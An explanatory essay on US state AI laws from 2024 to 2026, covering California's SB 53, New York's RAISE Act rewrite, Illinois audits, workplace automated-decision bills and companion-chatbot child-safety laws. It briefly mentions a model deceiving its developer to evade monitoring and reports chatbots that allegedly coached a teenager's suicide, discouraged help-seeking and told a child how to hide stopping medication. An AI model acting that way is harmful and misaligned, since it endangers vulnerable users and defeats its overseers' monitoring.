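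Anthropic's endorsement probably didn't change Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The company had told him in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and he vetoed that bill anyway. Better explanations are the removal of liability, the political cover his own experts gave him, and the near-silence of Google, Meta and OpenAI. These are hard to separate because the removal of liability helps explain the companies' near-silence. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

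### How New York rewrote a bill it had already passed

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Its Democratic sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, had written a bill closer to SB 1047. It covered companies that spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. It barred developers from releasing any model they determined posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

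Bores also wanted outside audits and whistleblower protection at first, but legislators removed both before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). His office believed that state labor law already protected most whistleblowers.

In most states, a governor who dislikes part of a bill must sign it or veto it. New York governors have another option, called a chapter amendment. The governor sends the sponsors a marked-up text, known as a redline, and they negotiate. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and legislators pass a second bill with the agreed changes when they return in January. If the sponsors refuse, the governor can veto the bill. For a bill passed in June, this gives lobbyists six months to focus on persuading the governor after the public hearings and votes are over.

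Hochul sent her redline on a Tuesday in December, which set a deadline of December 19. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported, citing people who had seen the document, that she had crossed out the whole act and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some* (2025), she treated this as her best offer, and the talks seemed at first to have stalled. The sponsors then won back some of what they had lost.

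| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's redline, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | As in SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
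| Penalty for later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

The redline figures come from David Dayen of *The American Prospect*. The final penalties come from *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary of the enacted text by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Gounardes and Bores also got a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can write rules, and the law says it may consider requiring additional reports. This may be their most valuable gain, since the office could demand information that the sponsors failed to get into the statute. But companies can lobby the office too, and rulemaking gets even less attention than a December negotiation.

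Some gains were single-word changes. New York's law requires developers to explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to explain how they "approach" risks. Hochul's signing memo had complained that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That complaint is fair when applied to the duty to avoid "unreasonable" risk, but it is harder to reconcile with a redline that omitted "detail".

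Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, and the rewrite on March 27, 2026. The rewrite takes effect on January 1, 2027. San Francisco Public Press had reported that the original would take effect on March 19 if the rewrite wasn't law by then, so New York's stronger original act may have been formally in force for eight days.

### Fundraisers on both sides

Ron Conway, the investor who opposed SB 1047, had also opposed the RAISE Act for months. San Francisco Public Press, citing *The New York Times*, reported that he and Julie Samuels, president of the industry group Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise campaign money in San Francisco. A Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted the act to look more like California's law, and Hochul's redline made that change.

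Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser, attended by AI experts and software engineers, that brought in nearly $250,000 for her 2026 reelection campaign. There is no published total for the San Francisco event to compare with that figure. Some of Dayen's sources suggested that Hochul held the bill for so long to collect money from both sides.

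The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before the deadline and sent New Yorkers text messages opposing the bill. Gounardes said the messages made it sound as if the bill would destroy "rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". His office put the industry's total spending in the millions, which is plausible, but the documented sum is far smaller. Meanwhile, a super PAC that Conway backed was campaigning against Bores, who was running for Congress.

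On the other side, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received supported the bill, and 84 percent of New Yorkers supported it in a poll. This support doesn't seem to have helped much once the bill reached the governor. Pepper Culpepper's argument about quiet politics fits this stage well, because the bargaining was private and concerned wording that few voters would read.

The money and the match between Tech:NYC's request and the redline make industry influence likely, but they don't prove that Hochul would have signed the June text otherwise. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, during the negotiations, and copying an existing California law made it harder to accuse New York of adding to a patchwork of conflicting rules. Hochul, who was seeking reelection, may also have preferred not to have the strictest AI law in the country.

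### Hollow laws or a shared floor

San Francisco Public Press concluded that lobbyists had hollowed out both laws. It estimated that the provisions moved into New York's act match California's wording by about 95 percent. Its best example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who steals them can try to strip out the safeguards and ask the model for help with a bioweapon. The June version of the RAISE Act would have required the company to report the theft within 72 hours. The amended act, like SB 53, counts the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

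This is a serious loss, because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt. Gounardes had written the clause to avoid California's gap, and he said of Hochul's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." SB 53 also requires a report, even if nobody has died, when a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The outlet therefore goes a little too far when it describes what remains as documentation after a disaster.

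Bores was more hopeful, saying the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", but a first step. The loss of some stronger clauses also mattered less than it might seem. As MultiState describes it, the ban on releasing dangerous models applied when the developer itself had determined that the risk was unreasonable, so a careless company could have avoided it by not investigating the risk closely.

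Supporters of SB 53 argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what the companies were already doing voluntarily. This was a good way to win votes, but it also meant conceding much of the critics' case. The two laws add the risk of a fine for a company that quietly abandons its safety practices when a rival speeds up, or that lies about them. This will probably matter more as competition increases, but a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

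The critics are right about incident reports and penalties. Whether the shared text becomes a minimum or a maximum standard depends on what other states do, and Illinois soon showed which.

### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same basic design, with New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It adds annual independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. The House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

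NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Each company publishes a single framework online, so people in other states can read it too.

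OpenAI's support shows why a uniform text suited both sides. A large developer that already had to comply in California could accept a similar law elsewhere at little extra cost, and safety groups could use its acceptance to ask for one more clause. The trade associations, whose members are more varied, had less to gain, and they lost. According to the website AnIntent, relaying another site's report, OpenAI had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill that would have limited laboratories' liability for catastrophic harm. If so, the company was still willing to fight over liability, the clause that had defeated SB 1047, but not over audits.

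The audits check only whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could keep all its promises and still release something risky. Vague promises are also a problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that an auditor can't check compliance with a statement that a company "may" ask for outside advice.

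Opponents also argued that there were no certified auditors to hire and no agreed way to audit a frontier model. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills that address part of this problem. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, sets criteria for independent organizations that assess AI systems. Companies can choose whether to take part. An earlier version would have created a state commission (California Senate Rules Committee (2026)), but the signed law gives the work to an existing agency. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law.

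BSA opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were settled, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Neither law forces a frontier developer to hire an auditor, because SB 53 still doesn't require audits. If Wiener's successors try to restore the audit requirement he cut in 2025, the industry will no longer be able to argue that California has no way of recognizing a qualified auditor, though it will still be able to argue that nobody agrees on what the auditor should measure.

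## California's unions and bills on automated decisions at work, 2024 to 2026

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, wrote a bill much like Colorado's AI Act in 2024 and another in 2025, but neither reached the governor. Unions did better with narrower bills on how employers use software to watch, discipline and fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the most important of these in 2025, then signed a revised version in September 2026 along with six other bills that unions wanted.

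### A discrimination bill cut back to employment

Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required AI developers to write impact assessments and send them to the state's Civil Rights Department. It would also have outlawed discriminatory AI in housing, finance, insurance, health care and other fields, with a $25,000 fine for each violation, according to KQED. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against it, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the drug company Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. The bill would have affected most of these companies as deployers of AI.

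In August 2024 the Senate Appropriations Committee limited the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. Two state agencies were already drafting rules that would probably curb AI discrimination at work, so the narrowed bill would have added little.

In the same weeks, Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblymember, dropped a bill on social media companies after the same committee weakened it with changes close to those Meta had recommended. He said opponents had deliberately targeted the Senate's appropriations process, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Something similar may have happened to AB 2930, but this evidence is only about Lowenthal's bill.

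### Hospitals, banks and counties against AB 1018

In 2025, Bauer-Kahan introduced another bill, AB 1018. The service employees' union, SEIU California, sponsored it with TechEquity Action, a Bay Area advocacy group. It had labor's backing from the start, whereas Colorado's unions had at first opposed their state's act.

Developers would have had to assess their systems before release and every year afterward, and eventually undergo outside audits. Deployers would have had to tell people before and after a consequential decision that software was involved, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Only public bodies could have sued, for up to $25,000 per violation.

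The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50–16 in June 2025. By September nearly 60 organizations had registered support. They included most of the kinds of groups that wanted such laws in other states, such as Consumer Reports, fair-housing lawyers and California's labor federation. More than 80 opponents had also registered, and a minority of them were technology companies' lobbies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1018* (2025) lists both sides.

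Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health and the California Medical Association opposed the bill, as did groups representing banks, credit unions, insurers, builders and staffing agencies. The bill also covered government, and Los Angeles County, the University of California, the state's election officials and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the courts, opposed it too.

Public agencies were unusually useful opponents because they also supplied the cost estimates that legislators use to decide whether the state can afford a bill. Local governments and the courts might each have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's hospitals expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterward. By comparison, the two state departments that would have done much of the enforcing asked for less than $5 million a year combined.

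Some of these estimates are suspect, since an agency that doesn't want a duty has a reason to read it broadly. The State Water Board warned that the definition could cover Excel workbooks, and legislators later exempted spreadsheets in response. The courts had a stronger objection. Judges use risk scores built by nonprofits, universities and the state of Virginia to help decide whom to hold before trial. Those developers had little financial reason to write assessments for California, so the courts might have lost the scores, though some of the criminal-justice groups that supported the bill may not have minded that.

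Lenders argued that federal law already makes them explain a refusal and lets applicants dispute the data behind it. They also said a right to appeal would require people to review mortgage applications by hand, which the industry hasn't regularly done for nearly thirty years. The point about existing law is a good argument for exempting lenders from some duties. The point about appeals could equally support the bill, because applicants most need an appeal when nobody at the bank has looked at their file. The sponsors' coalition cited lending models that were twice as likely to refuse Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances.

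Amendments on September 5, 2025 exempted much generative AI. A week later, Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more time for talks with Newsom and its opponents, according to LAist. She called this a pause to get the bill right, "not a retreat" (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, *1018 Legislative Update*, 2025).

The bill then sat in the Senate's inactive file until August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, according to FastDemocracy. The new text dropped the impact assessments and audits. It gave people an explanation and an appeal only after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or a much worse price, and it made allowances for health-care organizations that federal privacy law already covers.

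The Orange County Business Council called these changes "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill. Its *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) argued that California businesses already faced overlapping privacy, employment and consumer protection rules. It said another set, enforceable in court, would discourage small firms from adopting AI and add to the differences between states' rules.

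The Senate amended the bill again on August 28. California requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a final vote, so the Senate couldn't vote until August 31, the last day for passing bills. The Assembly would then have had to accept the changes within hours. GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) lists no action after August 30, when the Senate put the bill in line for a vote. The bill missed the deadline and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

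### From SB 7 to SB 947

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. According to Fisher Phillips, it would also have restricted software that predicted workers' behavior, inferred traits such as religion, or interfered with union rights. Employers would have had to tell workers and job applicants in writing that they used software in employment decisions.

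The legislature passed the bill in September 2025. Steven Choi, a Republican senator, asked for a veto, objecting that the bill regulated low-risk software, applied even when a person took part in the decision, and counted independent contractors as workers (Choi, *Veto Request*, 2025).

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but in his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to "the most innocuous tools". He also wrote that the bill didn't directly address misuse. Another reason, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), was that forthcoming state privacy agency rules partly covered the subject. CalChamber (2025) thanked him for hearing a "broad, diverse coalition" and asked for a "thoughtful, targeted approach" instead.

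McNerney's next version, SB 947, became narrower as it went along.

| | SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947, signed September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing or discipline by software alone | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Notice before using the software | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Notice after a firing or discipline | Required | Required | Required |
| Predicting workers' behavior | Restricted | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only in connection with punishing workers for using their legal rights |
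| Final Assembly vote | 45–17 | | 53–14 |
| Final Senate vote | 28–9 | | 29–10 |

The SB 7 votes come from the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7* (2025). The Assembly vote on SB 947 comes from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), which lists the Senate vote as 28–10, but LegiScan's *CA SB947* lists it as 29–10.

McNerney removed the advance notice at the beginning, which a CalMatters story carried by Local News Matters called "a nod to Newsom". The ban on predicting behavior lasted until at least June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) still listed it. It is missing from McNerney's summary of the final bill and from the summary in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, by DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026).

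The surviving rule bars employers from using software to "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their rights. The committee's June summary gives the wording as "predict or take". If that summary is exact, the prediction alone could have broken the law under the earlier wording, whereas now the employer also has to act on it against someone. The change would matter for a product the committee's staff had described, whose "Union Vulnerability Index" flags groups of employees who may be likely to organize.

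These cuts address most of the veto message. An employer that uses software only to draw up schedules doesn't have to send anyone a notice, and the main duties begin when software helps to discipline or fire someone, where the potential for misuse is clear. But the bill still overlapped with the privacy agency's rules. The June version exempted employers from similar notice rules in other state laws unless they were subject to the state's consumer-privacy act, so larger companies would still have had two sets of rules to follow.

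If a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver because a camera in the van recorded unsafe driving, the company can't fire her on that recommendation alone under SB 947. If the recommendation is the company's main reason, a person has to corroborate it, perhaps by watching the footage. The company must then tell her that it used the software and, if she asks, describe the data behind the decision.

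The committee cited a similar case, in which cameras marked drivers down when other cars cut them off. But those drivers lost bonuses, not jobs, so the signed law might not have helped them. An employer can also say that a manager weighed the software's score among several factors and did not rely solely or primarily on it. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. SB 947 has no private right of action, so a fired worker who doubts the employer's account has to persuade the labor commissioner or a prosecutor to take up the case.

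### Nine bills and a presidential campaign

On February 4, 2026, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labor federation and a former assemblymember, held a news conference near the capitol in Sacramento. Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, joined her, as did the heads of five state federations, including Iowa's. They said Newsom, who was widely expected to run for president in 2028, would have to do more about AI and work if he wanted union help. Gonzalez doubted that members would "walk precincts" for him otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that a Nevada leader made the same demand.

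It made sense to apply pressure here. Newsom was in his last year as governor and wasn't facing reelection, but unions can supply the volunteers a presidential candidate needs in early-voting states. The state budget gave Newsom a reason to resist, because California faced a projected $18 billion deficit and depended increasingly on taxes from the AI boom. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that week that she wouldn't want to be a governor who caused a recession before running for federal office.

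Gonzalez said in February that the federation would sponsor or support two dozen bills. By September labor leaders were pressing Newsom to sign nine, whose sponsors included the Teamsters, the nurses' union and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had backed SB 1047. Newsom signed seven and vetoed two, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

Besides SB 947, the seven bills included SB 951, which requires employers to give more information about mass layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring. AB 1331 bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms. A broader surveillance bill, apparently an earlier version of AB 1331, fell short of votes in 2025. AB 1883 bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except for safety.

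Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. AB 1883 may stop this scoring if an empathy score counts as a judgment about emotion.

Both vetoed bills would have protected health-care workers. One was probably AB 2575, which would have let clinicians override an AI tool's advice and stopped the tool's makers and hospitals from using that choice as a defense when patients sue. It passed the legislature but isn't among the signed bills that the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) listed that day, and the governor's summary includes nothing like its limit on legal defenses. Newsom signed AB 1979, a nurses' union bill that keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions.

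The unions were pleased anyway. Gonzalez said Newsom was "catching up" with public opinion and that AI in health care needed more work. An AFL-CIO spokesman said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

### Why Newsom signed in 2026

The unions' threat is the obvious explanation for why Newsom vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill but signed the second. He vetoed the first before the unions made their threat public and signed the second afterward, in the same month he visited South Carolina, an early primary state. In May, Smith (2026) had described him in *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI* as walking a fine political line on the subject. On the day of the signing, reporters asked Newsom whether he had set a deadline for deciding whether to run for president, and he hedged, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

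But McNerney had also removed most of what the governor objected to, so a governor with no presidential plans could have signed SB 947 without contradicting his veto of SB 7. The narrower bill did better with legislators too, who weren't the target of the threat in the same way. It got eight more Assembly votes than SB 7 and finished one short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

Newsom's two vetoes help a little in separating these explanations. Unions pressed for all nine bills at once and backed each with the same threat, so the threat can't explain why he signed some and vetoed others. If AB 2575 was one of the two, he may have vetoed it because it would have exposed hospitals and software companies to larger losses in court, whereas the workplace bills left enforcement to public officials.

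Public opinion is the weakest of the usual explanations for the change. In a Gallup poll cited by Local News Matters, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI even if they slowed innovation, but Newsom vetoed SB 7 a month after Gallup released the poll in September 2025. Voters may have grown more worried during 2026, which would have made the unions' threat more convincing. Newsom also had a new reason to look like a regulator, because President Trump had just announced a voluntary accord with technology executives. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) contrasts the state's laws with the White House in its opening lines.

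Most likely, the narrower text made SB 947 acceptable to the governor and the threat gave him a reason to sign it. The threat probably mattered more for bills he had never publicly objected to, because signing them would not contradict an earlier position.

### Why the broader bill did worse

Public support and narrower wording don't explain why AB 1018 failed in the legislature while SB 947 passed. Surveys found that most Californians wanted protection from AI in general, not only at work. AB 1018's author had cut the bill at least as heavily as McNerney cut SB 947. The labor federation and dozens of other groups also supported AB 1018 in 2025.

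One difference is how many organizations each bill would have changed, though both covered government as well as business. An employer fires or disciplines only a few of its workers each year and already keeps records when it does. But AB 1018 applied whenever software helped decide on a loan, a rental, a hospital patient's care, a college place or a public benefit. It would have affected county offices and credit unions every day, and legislators hear from both.

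AB 1018 also carried larger possible penalties than SB 947. Under AB 1018 as it stood in 2025, a deployer that failed to notify 1,000 rejected applicants could have faced $25 million in penalties if a court counted each failure as a violation and imposed the maximum. The June text of SB 947 set a penalty of $500 per violation, or $500,000 for 1,000 violations, although it also allowed claims for damages. AB 1018's larger penalties gave employers a stronger reason to keep lobbying even after Bauer-Kahan had given up the assessments and audits.

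The unions' strongest threat also couldn't help AB 1018 directly, because their leverage was over a governor who wanted to be president, and the bill died one step before it reached him. Legislators may have expected a veto, since Bauer-Kahan had already paused the bill once to negotiate with him. But there is no public record of why she revived the bill late or how many votes it was likely to get.

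Workplace bills also had the advantage that their supporters could agree on what to ask for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had wanted nearly everything in SB 1047 removed, but *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026), written for the foundation, counts SB 947 and AB 1883 among the year's wins and credits the foundation's "labor partners". A rule against firing people by software alone protects workers from a machine's mistakes whether or not anyone can prove discrimination, and legislators can write it without settling how to test software for bias.

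## Laws on chatbots and children, 2025 to 2026

In the same month as the union bills, Newsom signed SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots and children that had met much less resistance. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, while SB 947 drew 24 no votes across the two chambers. By then twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, including Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which all have Republican governors. Broad bills on AI discrimination made almost no progress in the same period.

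### Parents, attorneys general and a short list of opponents

Adam Raine, a California teenager, took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. His parents, Matthew and Maria, became the best-known advocates of SB 1119, which the legislators who introduced it called Adam's Law. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes other cases, including a 14-year-old in Florida who died after a chatbot discouraged him from seeking help and a Texas teenager with autism who withdrew from his family. Applicants seldom learn that software rejected them, but these parents could read the conversations and repeat them to legislators.

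Their allies included Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and lobbies on children's issues. The California Catholic Conference and the Los Angeles school district also supported SB 1119. The committee's June 2026 list of registered positions includes no pediatricians' group, so doctors were less visible in this fight than parents.

In December 2025 the attorneys general of more than 40 states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that groomed children, encouraged violence or suggested drugs. One chatbot had told a child how to hide that they had stopped taking a prescribed medication, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). That many signatures had to come from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026)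 also reported interest in regulation from both parties as lawsuits over teenagers' deaths increased.

The opposition was small because these laws affect few organizations. Eight groups opposed SB 1119 in June, counting those that wanted amendments, compared with more than 80 that had opposed AB 1018. California's definition of a companion chatbot leaves out customer-service bots, video-game characters and smart speakers, so banks, hospitals and counties could ignore the bill.

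Republicans could also present such laws as support for parents, and Trump had told federal officials in a December 2025 order to leave child-safety laws alone. But Florida's House twice refused to vote on such a bill, even though Governor DeSantis wanted it.

### Child-safety groups abandon SB 243

Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, wrote California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243. A company must have a published protocol for conversations about suicide, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis line. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must tell users that it isn't one. Every three hours, the company must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

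Business groups usually fight hardest against that last clause, yet CCIA ended up supporting the bill. It had opposed an earlier version but said the amended one avoided an "overbroad ban on AI products", according to CalMatters (2025). The trade group TechNet still opposed the bill.

The advocacy groups Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight withdrew their support for SB 243 over the same amendments, which they said conceded too much to the industry. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The bill's text partly supports his criticism. The protections for minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, and the rule on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement to have sex. A chatbot could probably carry on a written romance with a 13-year-old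 without breaking that rule.

Both groups moved to Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or crime, or of having sexual conversations. Its supporters wanted companies to make their products safe before children could use them.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day he announced signing SB 243. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. The objection is serious because a determined user can get a language model to produce almost anything, so a cautious company might have shut children out. AB 1064's supporters could answer that a company shouldn't sell chatbots to children if it can't rule out harmful conversations.

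Newsom could veto AB 1064 more easily because he had a milder bill to sign, SB 243, which he described at length in his veto message. The privacy group EPIC also thought AB 1064 had the more substantial limits. The trade group CCIA had presumably seen that a milder bill would make a veto easier. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against the year's measures in the first six months of the session, according to Tech Oversight.

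### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025 Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative that would let voters pass the rules themselves. It would have banned children from using some AI systems. In December OpenAI proposed its own initiative, which largely restated existing law. Each provided that the measure with more yes votes would prevail, according to CalMatters (2026). Voters who wanted protection for children might have approved both and ended up with the weaker one.

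OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot measures in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The merged measure required independent safety audits and barred chatbots from promoting isolation or romance to minors. But Common Sense Media gave up the private right of action in its original draft, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said he didn't want to confuse voters with competing measures.

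The deal split the child-safety groups again. Tech Oversight's California branch had sided with Common Sense Media on AB 1064, but it now joined the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy in saying that the ballot measure would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Critics also wrote that the measure defined harm too narrowly.

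Adam Billen of Encode pointed out that only OpenAI could withdraw the initiative or pay to collect signatures for it. In an article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he called filing an initiative and putting money behind it a common tactic in California. The tactic works because, according to Ballotpedia, the legislature generally can't change a voter-approved law without asking voters again, unless the initiative allows it. Legislators who wanted stronger rules therefore had a reason to pass their own bill before November.

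It's hard to say how much this pressure mattered. Senate staff traced SB 1119 to meetings in response to the AB 1064 veto, and Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill. Still, like the ballot measure, the bill included independent audits. OpenAI cited its work on the measure in August when it urged Newsom to sign SB 1119, so legislation had probably overtaken the initiative before voters could decide.

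### Adam's Law

Padilla, who had written SB 243, and Bauer-Kahan, who had written AB 1064, were on different sides of the 2025 split but wrote SB 1119 together. The third author, Buffy Wicks, chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

In April only three groups had registered in support of the bill, and its opponents included the Children's Advocacy Institute as well as the usual trade associations. By June, Common Sense Media supported the bill and the Institute had changed its position to "support if amended." The Institute wanted to copy parts of a New York bill, including a presumption that a chatbot caused a child's injury if it had encouraged the harmful conduct. Committee staff replied that this could appear to tip the courts toward one side.

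OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) cites a Politico report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to reach Newsom in the last week of August. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly. On August 28 legislators narrowed the grounds on which families could sue. Nobody has shown that Altman caused the change, but the final bill was easier on companies than the June version in several ways.

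| | June 2026 | Passed August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a parent | When a child faces a substantial risk of harm | When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows it has happened |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Advertising in a child's chats | Companies must prevent it | Labeled, age-appropriate ads allowed if they don't use the child's data |
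| Lawsuits by families | Actual harm from any violation | Harm from failures on crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings or banned replies |

If a chatbot encourages a 15-year-old to hurt herself and she does, her parents can sue, but only a public prosecutor can act if the company skips its audit. This gives families less than the June text would have, but more than the merged ballot measure would have.

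The law kept the core of what the child-safety groups wanted. Companies must set time limits that only a parent can change, and take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery and replies that isolate children from family and friends. Tobey and colleagues call it the only US law that requires operators to assess the risks to children comprehensively and undergo independent child-safety audits.

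OpenAI had favored a national approach to AI rules in 2025, but in 2026 its vice president Ann O'Leary said the company was "happy to support this bill". The company faced a lawsuit over Raine's death and warnings from the state's attorney general, so continued opposition would have looked bad. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, with protections for users aged 13 to 17, so it already did some of what the law would require.

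Anthropic negotiated its way out of SB 1119 because it doesn't allow users under 18, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*. Other companies could also avoid the cost of compliance by barring minors. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 for fear that it would exclude children from chatbots, and under SB 1119 some companies may choose to exclude them.

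### Eleven other states

The count of twelve states comes from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), which lists California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Other counts differ because they use different definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes New Hampshire, Utah and Maine among the five states with chatbot laws in 2025, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with such laws in 2026 alone.

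All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to direct those who mention suicide to sources of help. These requirements are cheap to meet, and a company can build the necessary features once for the whole country. New York and Rhode Island add no special protection for minors, while the other states differ mainly in how far they go to protect children.

| | California, after SB 1119 | Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Georgia |
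|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Any that simulate human conversation, with exceptions | Mostly those that sustain a relationship |
| Finding out a user's age | Signal from the device's operating system or app store | Commercially reasonable estimate | The same, but only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content |
| Independent audit | Yes | No | No |

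Like Colorado's and Oregon's laws, Georgia's requires a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, which goes further than a single message with a hotline number. Its lighter rule on age fits the narrower problem its legislators seem to have had in mind.

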